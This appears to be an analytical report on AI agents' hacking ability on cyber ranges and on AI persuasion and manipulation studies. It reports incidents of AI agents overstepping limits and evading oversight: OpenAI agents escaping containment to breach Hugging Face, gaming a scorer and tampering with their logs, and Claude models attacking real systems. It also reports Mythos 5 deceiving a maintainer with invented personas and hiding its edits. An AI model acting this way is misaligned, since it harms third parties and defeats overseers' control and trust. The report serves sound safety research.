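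Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A larger budget may do little for the parts of an intrusion that are hard to check, such as judging whether a security team has noticed anything. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

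### How fast the time horizon is growing

AISI tracks progress over time with a large collection of separate hacking tasks, because two ranges were too few to show a trend. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like these when given 2.5 million tokens per task.

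In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would almost triple in a year at the slower rate and grow nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

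The direction of these estimates is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Removing any one model from the data gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate doesn't depend on a single model's result. METR found a similar rate in its separate work on software tasks. But AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

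The long tasks are the weakest part of AISI's test. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the budget limit. Because both models could solve all six, AISI had a reasonable idea of their minimum time horizon but very little idea of the maximum.

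The token budget also affects the estimated horizon and its doubling time. For the best models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. As of May, the longest task in the collection took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. Among models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3.

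The tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, so an agent with a 14-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a human intruder does in 14 hours. Forecasters who use the horizon to estimate how long an agent could operate inside a guarded company are misreading it.

### A harder test and a combined index

Irregular's private benchmark, CyScenarioBench, is closer to a range than to a set of puzzles because the model has to carry out a complete operation. Its score is the share of runs it finishes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports scores of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. These results date from June 2026 or earlier, and the models that beat AISI's harder ranges later in the year may do much better.

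A score of 36.7% is a useful corrective to the near-perfect results on AISI's separate tasks, since a model can solve every long puzzle and still fail to finish most complete operations. How reassuring this is depends on which runs fail. If each run independently had a 36.7% chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. If the model instead finished the same third of the scenarios every time and never finished the others, retrying would not help. The overall score doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

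Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's ranges and CyScenarioBench, into one index. Mythos Preview's score on this index was what the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for a model released about seven months later. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

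The index helped settle a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which had come out without causing a catastrophe. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on newer, harder benchmarks. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons used to argue otherwise relied on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored too near the maximum to show a difference.

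But the index mostly measures how well a model can write a working attack on a known flaw. Only one of the benchmarks focuses on defence, and few require a complete operation. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos Preview had advanced it. In May 2026, 21 major organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, after many had used the model to search their software. They had also started spending far more on searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited, and raised four false alarms.

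### What the ranges leave out

AISI and CAISI acknowledge that The Last Ones differs from a real company's network. Nobody monitors it, and it lacks the defensive software that many companies use. Agents lose no points for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the goal, so a solution is guaranteed, although the agent knows less than the designers do.

The lack of alarms on the ranges matters most for judging how close agents are to a takeover. An agent can keep trying on a range until its tokens run out, but the same persistence might get it detected on a guarded network. The ranges therefore provide almost no evidence about stealth, which METR identified as one of the agents' main weaknesses.

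The agent also starts inside the network, so the ranges don't test whether it can break in. This makes them less realistic as tests of an outside attacker, but more realistic as tests of a rogue deployment inside an AI company.

Some differences may make a range harder than real life. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network with no real users has less to search but also fewer ways in. It has no tired employees to fool and no forgotten old machines. So results from ranges don't simply exaggerate what an agent could do on a real network, although the agent has a large advantage because no defenders respond.

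### Better-defended networks

AISI has since built ranges with stronger protection. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal, so nobody could be certain beforehand that one existed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range's defences, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic and attack-detection software on each machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

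Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A technical fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, though AISI notes that it might have with more time or tokens.

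These numbers are much stronger evidence of reliability than the earlier results of 3 or 6 out of 10. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. AISI also saw the Astra models do what it called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its earlier ranges. This weakens the objection that agents succeed only by following a path the designers left for them.

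A typical successful run was slower than the headlines suggested. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These costs are tiny compared with what a company's research could be worth. The times are more encouraging for defenders, because a security team would have most of a day, or nearly two days, to notice the intrusion. But an agent that detected monitoring might behave differently and take more or less time.

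Zero Energy's automatic protection was running, but no person or AI investigated alerts or responded to the attack. AISI's result therefore shows that the Astra models can get past fairly good static defences. It doesn't show whether they could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage.

The models had other advantages. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, as they normally are in tests of maximum ability. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network. AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget,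 better tools or a human guide might improve it.

Results from other models suggest that the added protection makes ranges harder to finish. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three more new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 finished one of them in 2 of 10 attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 3. Neither model finished Zero Energy. Mythos Preview, which is slightly weaker than Mythos 5 on most hacking benchmarks, had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The ranges also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the defences.

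Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Moonshot AI released the weights in November 2026, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies, and users can remove any safeguards. AISI reports that the model didn't refuse any of the tasks it was given. People who want to use AI to attack weakly defended networks therefore no longer need a leading American AI company to give them access to a model.

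The next version of Zero Energy will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in, but it won't by itself show how agents perform when defenders respond to the attack.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a test in which a second AI agent defends the network. The defender watches system records and network traffic for signs of an attack, and can respond by changing passwords, blocking connections, cutting off machines that the attacker has reached, or setting up decoys. An early mistake by the attacker might therefore lead the defender to close a route that the attacker needs later.

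The defender has full knowledge of the network and administrative access to it, while the attacker has to discover everything for itself. This is fair, since a company should know its own computers better than an intruder does. But in some of the experiments, the defender also started 30 minutes before the attacker, to explore and strengthen the network. Real security teams seldom get that warning. They have to stay alert for months without knowing whether anyone is coming, and a test that lasts a few hours can't measure how well a defender does that.

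## What AI-run intrusions outside simulations have shown

Between November 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which AI agents did most or all of the work of breaking into real organisations. The intrusions involved real data, and in one case defenders noticed the attack and stopped it. But they were not designed to measure the models' abilities, and most public information about them comes from the companies that made the models.

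### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude, its family of models, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which is one target in six if a handful means about five.

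People set the goal and picked the targets. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, looking for weaknesses and sorting through stolen data. People also approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen login details, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission.

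The 80 to 90% figure measures share of the labour, which is a poor guide to who was indispensable. A burglar who chooses the house, decides when to go in and picks what to take may carry very little himself, but the burglary wouldn't happen without him. Anthropic based its estimate on the pattern and speed of the activity, which peaked at several requests per second. No human could type requests that fast, but speed can't show how much the operators thought and planned between sessions.

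Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these mistakes are easy to catch, since trying a password shows whether it works, but it is harder for a model to notice that it has overrated a document. A spy agency has staff who can check for this, while an AI acting for itself would have to rely on its own judgment.

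The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, but the campaign went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and warned affected organisations. This protection depends on the attackers using a model that runs on its developer's computers, since no developer would be watching a group that had downloaded an open-weight model.

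The evidence also suggests that the group handed its continuing access to other teams after the first break-ins. If so, people took over the job of staying inside the networks. Anthropic named none of the victims and could see only what the group did with Claude, so outsiders have little way to check how much the model contributed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, rather than a human, chose Hugging Face as the target. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they decided that breaking into Hugging Face might help them pass.

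*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and Redwood Research, gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. It draws on about 1,300 records of their runs, including their written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

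The test conditions made trouble more likely. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it gave some agents far larger computing budgets than its customers can buy. Many of the tasks were also impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in about 30 to 40% of cases the specified flaw can't produce the hidden text. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these. The agents had days to look for other ways to complete impossible tasks, whereas a small computing budget would soon have stopped them.

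The agents did the work without human direction. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others specialised in particular parts of the attack. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. They also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and once missed an objection period because it lasted only about 40 seconds.

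After getting around the controls that should have kept them offline, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

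Fortune (2026) reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack and that most of these failed. The agents ran destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud services only as simulations. The failures did little to stop the attack, because the agents could learn from them and try something else. A break-in evidently doesn't require a long run without mistakes, so the error rates of current models aren't reassuring.

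Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's initial statement (2026), published on July 21, had described a narrow effort to obtain solutions from Hugging Face's database. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave learning how the scorer worked as a reason. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer.

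The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and hundreds of them spent days breaking into a company to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have handed in what they had and passed. The agents showed impressive hacking skill but terrible judgment, which is consistent with METR's finding that agents do much better when they can easily check their progress.

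Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some thought it was unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. A few refused to take part. Some considered alerting a human, but none of them did. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, then dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The agents showed some restraint about manipulating people while they were breaking into servers, but one exchange is weak evidence of a general reluctance.

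Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, with help from AI-based detection, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that Hugging Face's defenders first tried a model from a leading American company, but its safeguards interfered with their work, so they switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Safeguards that block attackers can also block defenders, and in this case the attacking models were running with reduced safeguards.

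On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20, a week after the main intrusion ended, it found evidence that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI also left the exact prompt out of its report, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how clearly it had told the agents what they were allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made the permitted method clear.

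Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier chances to intervene that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that stopping it wasn't necessary.

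OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the agents went unnoticed for a week because nobody was watching the right records, and that week is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. But OpenAI improved its monitors after learning of the incident, and a monitor tuned to one incident might do worse on the next.

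The attack ended after many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12 and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the agents that stopped on July 12, so nobody knows how much further they would have gone.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. They also warned that its summaries might make the agents seem better organised or more impressive than they were. The counts of agents and messages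 are therefore safer to rely on than the descriptions of the agents' teamwork.

The incident is also a poor guide to how often OpenAI's public products would do such things. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and OpenAI's customers run far more agents than it used in this test.

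### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

In each case, the testers had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network and had told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. Claude carried out the intrusions on its own. It used basic methods against weak security, so the intrusions required much less skill than the one at Hugging Face.

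Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious incident. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the systems were real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on a public site. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the site's security removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

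In the same run, Mythos 5 thought it needed a phone number to open an account, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. None worked, and it had to find a way to do without. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI copies earn enough to rent more hardware. This model couldn't get enough money for a phone number, though one failure proves little about what agents can earn when someone sets them up to do it. Still, having to pay for a phone number is an ordinary obstacle that a cyber range would leave out.

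In the last intrusion, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets on the internet and got into one company's application. The model later determined that the company was unrelated to the exercise and stopped without being told to.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it went looking, up to three months after the first break-in. The damage was limited because the models were looking only for the hidden text and had no use for most of what they could reach, and because one of them stopped on its own. Detection limited the damage only when the public site automatically removed Mythos 5's software.

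Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This assessment is fair for most of the runs, since the models had false information about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

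Anthropic is also somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it rightly adds that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend. Most runs presumably never led the model to a real company, so the figure of six runs out of 141,006 doesn't mean that Claude would attack one only once in about 23,500 opportunities.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company was planning an independent review with METR. It also discussed a separate incident in AISI's testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

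### Whether the benchmarks predicted this

The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do it should not have surprised anyone. Models had already taken over AISI's simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software while attempting FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's benchmarks. Many of these tests required a model to combine several weaknesses, as the agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI similarly wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

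IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* includes a second-hand account of an authorised test on real networks. Senator Warner said in June that the general who jointly leads the National Security Agency had told him about the test, in which Mythos reportedly broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If this is accurate, it is stronger evidence than any test on a cyber range, because the agency presumably protects those systems well. But the agency has published nothing about the test, and the senator's account doesn't include how much access or human help the model had.

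Epoch AI is right about the central point. Anyone who had dismissed the range results as irrelevant to real companies should have changed their mind in July. The benchmark scores existed before the attack, so this isn't purely hindsight, although it is easier to pick out the matching tests after an event. Epoch AI also separated the models' ability from their decision to use it, and admitted that the details would have been hard to predict. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack had surprised her, largely because of how the agents behaved.

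The benchmarks usually score agents that work alone, but in July hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even in a very long run. A benchmark score for one agent could therefore understate what many copies can do together.

Anthropic's incidents suggest another difference between ranges and the internet, which is that an agent on the internet can choose among many targets. In a range, it has to break into the one network it is given, however well protected. On the internet, an agent that doesn't care whom it attacks can look at 9,000 targets and get into the weakest. Suppose only one company in a thousand has security bad enough for a particular agent to break in. The agent would fail almost every time if someone else chose the target, but if it could try 9,000 companies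 chosen at random, it would almost certainly get into at least one.

An attacker who needs money, data or a place to work from can accept any victim, which makes real intrusions easier than range scores suggest. That flexibility helps much less with takeover, which would probably require control of particular organisations such as AI companies, governments and armed forces. Humans picked the organisations in advance in only one of these cases, the 2025 espionage campaign, and most of those intrusions apparently failed, though the campaign used much older models.

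The spread of capable open-weight models is now providing a better test of the benchmarks. In July, Epoch AI predicted many more real attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if this level of ability became widely available. No open-weight model had it then, but by November one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was comparable to Mythos 5. If the benchmarks measure the abilities that real attacks require, serious attacks by people using downloaded models should become more common during 2027. If attacks don't increase, something outside the tests must be holding attackers back, such as better defences or the difficulty of making money from a break-in.

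### How far the cases fall short of takeover

None of the agents kept control for long. At Hugging Face, they were locked out about two days after their first successful break-in. They lasted longer inside OpenAI, where they kept attacking the company's research systems until July 19 and gained administrator access to a group of machines. That day, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents from a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access.

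This is the closest thing in the public record to a lasting foothold. It is worrying because no single agent had to keep running; a later agent could pick up where another had stopped. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could shut down the test runs, remove the accounts the agents had created and rebuild the affected systems. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and would have needed to run somewhere else to survive a determined response.

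The cases also contain no example of agents beating a defender who was actively fighting them. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one of the remaining agents decided the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. This roughly fits METR's finding that agents are weak at predicting opponents. But the episode isn't a fair test of the group at its best, because the main coordinators had already stopped running.

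The cases are less clear evidence of power-seeking. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of valuing control for its own sake. But Carlsmith argues that agents with faulty objectives would seek power as a means to something else, and many of these agents did collect access that might be useful later. In the AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details.

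The task was the main limit on what these agents tried to do. Stolen access to Hugging Face would have been useless to them once the test ended. An agent with a goal lasting years would have a reason to keep and protect such access, but none of the agents in these cases had such a goal.

The public record also omits undetected and undisclosed intrusions. The victims in Anthropic's case learned of theirs only because Anthropic searched its old records after a competitor's accident. An agent good at hiding would be the least likely to appear in the public record, so the absence of a lasting AI-run intrusion there is only modest evidence that none has occurred.

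## Whether AI can deceive and manipulate people over many steps

The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access once people noticed them. To keep it, they would have had to mislead those people, perhaps for months. People who argue that an AI could take over usually assume it could do this, but the evidence is much patchier than it is for hacking.

Part of the trouble is that people use "manipulation" for very different achievements. Suppose the building firm's payment agent is trying to send money to a supplier that doesn't deserve it. In a single chat, it might convince the bookkeeper that the supplier does good work. Getting the bookkeeper to approve a payment that harms the firm would be harder, and it would be harder still to hide the payment for a year while the bookkeeper reads the bank statements and an accountant checks the books. Researchers have measured changes of opinion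 in great detail. They know less about getting people to act against their own interest, and very little about keeping up a deception while the target checks.

### Changing an opinion in one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at AISI and several universities published the largest persuasion study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. In the study, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The topics were drawn from 707 political issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

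Across the study's conditions, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also estimated that a determined campaigner using the best combination of model, training and instructions could move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. A 26.1-point shift would take someone from 30 to about 56, past the middle of the scale.

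A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a chat with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more.

In this study, giving the model personal information about the people it was trying to persuade added less than half a point to its effect, though many people worry that an AI will persuade them by learning about their personality and finding their weak spots. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter even more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart.

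The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used its choice at each turn. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who could never afford to train a leading model can therefore still build persuasive AI.

The more persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

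In a second set of experiments, with 18,978 conversations, several of the same researchers tested whether people could match AI models at changing opinions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

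The AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

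These AI systems seem to persuade people through the sheer quantity of their arguments. Yudkowsky instead imagined an AI that would find whatever it took to persuade a particular gatekeeper. Quantity works partly because people are bad at spotting errors as they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed somebody's lasting support would probably have to keep talking to them. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, strengthen it, or make people tired of the AI.

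### Getting people to act against their own interest

Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, so these results provide little evidence about whether an AI could get someone to make one. Researchers can't ethically trick people into serious harm, so their experiments have to use small stakes.

In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations. Participants gave up real money, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against their own interest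 in the sense that matters for takeover.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that paid participants for correct answers while a persuader argued for one of two options. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by succeeding. On roughly half of the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

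People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. This fell to 62% when human persuaders argued for the wrong answers, and to 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about twice as much as people who had a financial reason to mislead. Even so, participants picked the wrong answer less than half the time when Claude argued for it, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so newer ones may well be more persuasive.

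The most detailed recent study of manipulation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by stirring up fear or creating false urgency. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

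The results depended heavily on the subject. With investments, both versions of the AI were better than the cards at changing people's choices and at getting them to stake some of a real bonus on those choices. With public policy, the AI changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no clear effect on donations. The AI did worst with health supplements, where it had no clear effect on what people did. The cards may have been unusually convincing there because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users.

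In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% without being told to. Yet the more manipulative version was often no more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to measure how dangerous a model is, because how often it tries to manipulate people may have little to do with how often it succeeds.

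OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, the scammers worked from Cambodia and used both manual ChatGPT prompts and automated chatbots to keep conversations going. Romance scams can cost people a great deal of money, so the stakes are far more realistic than a £1 bonus. But people designed this scam and stepped into the conversations, so the AI was helping human deceivers rather than replacing them.

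### Keeping up a deception while the target checks

In most persuasion experiments, participants never find out whether their partner was telling the truth. The quiz by Liu and colleagues is more revealing because some participants knew the correct answer to a question and could see that the persuader was arguing for a wrong one.

On the first question, participants followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice only 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Participants followed human persuaders at about that same lower rate, which did not fall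 in the same situation.

So an AI that gets caught can lose its whole advantage within a few minutes. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and some of the drop might reflect which participants knew the answers. But DeepSeek v3 showed the same pattern in a follow-up.

The most serious known attempt by an AI to deceive a suspicious person took place outside any persuasion experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in July 2026, when the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

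Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single long effort, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence. In it, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

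Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent did so because it was persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI admits that its own choices made the behaviour more likely, including never telling the agents not to try to manipulate people. It also cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

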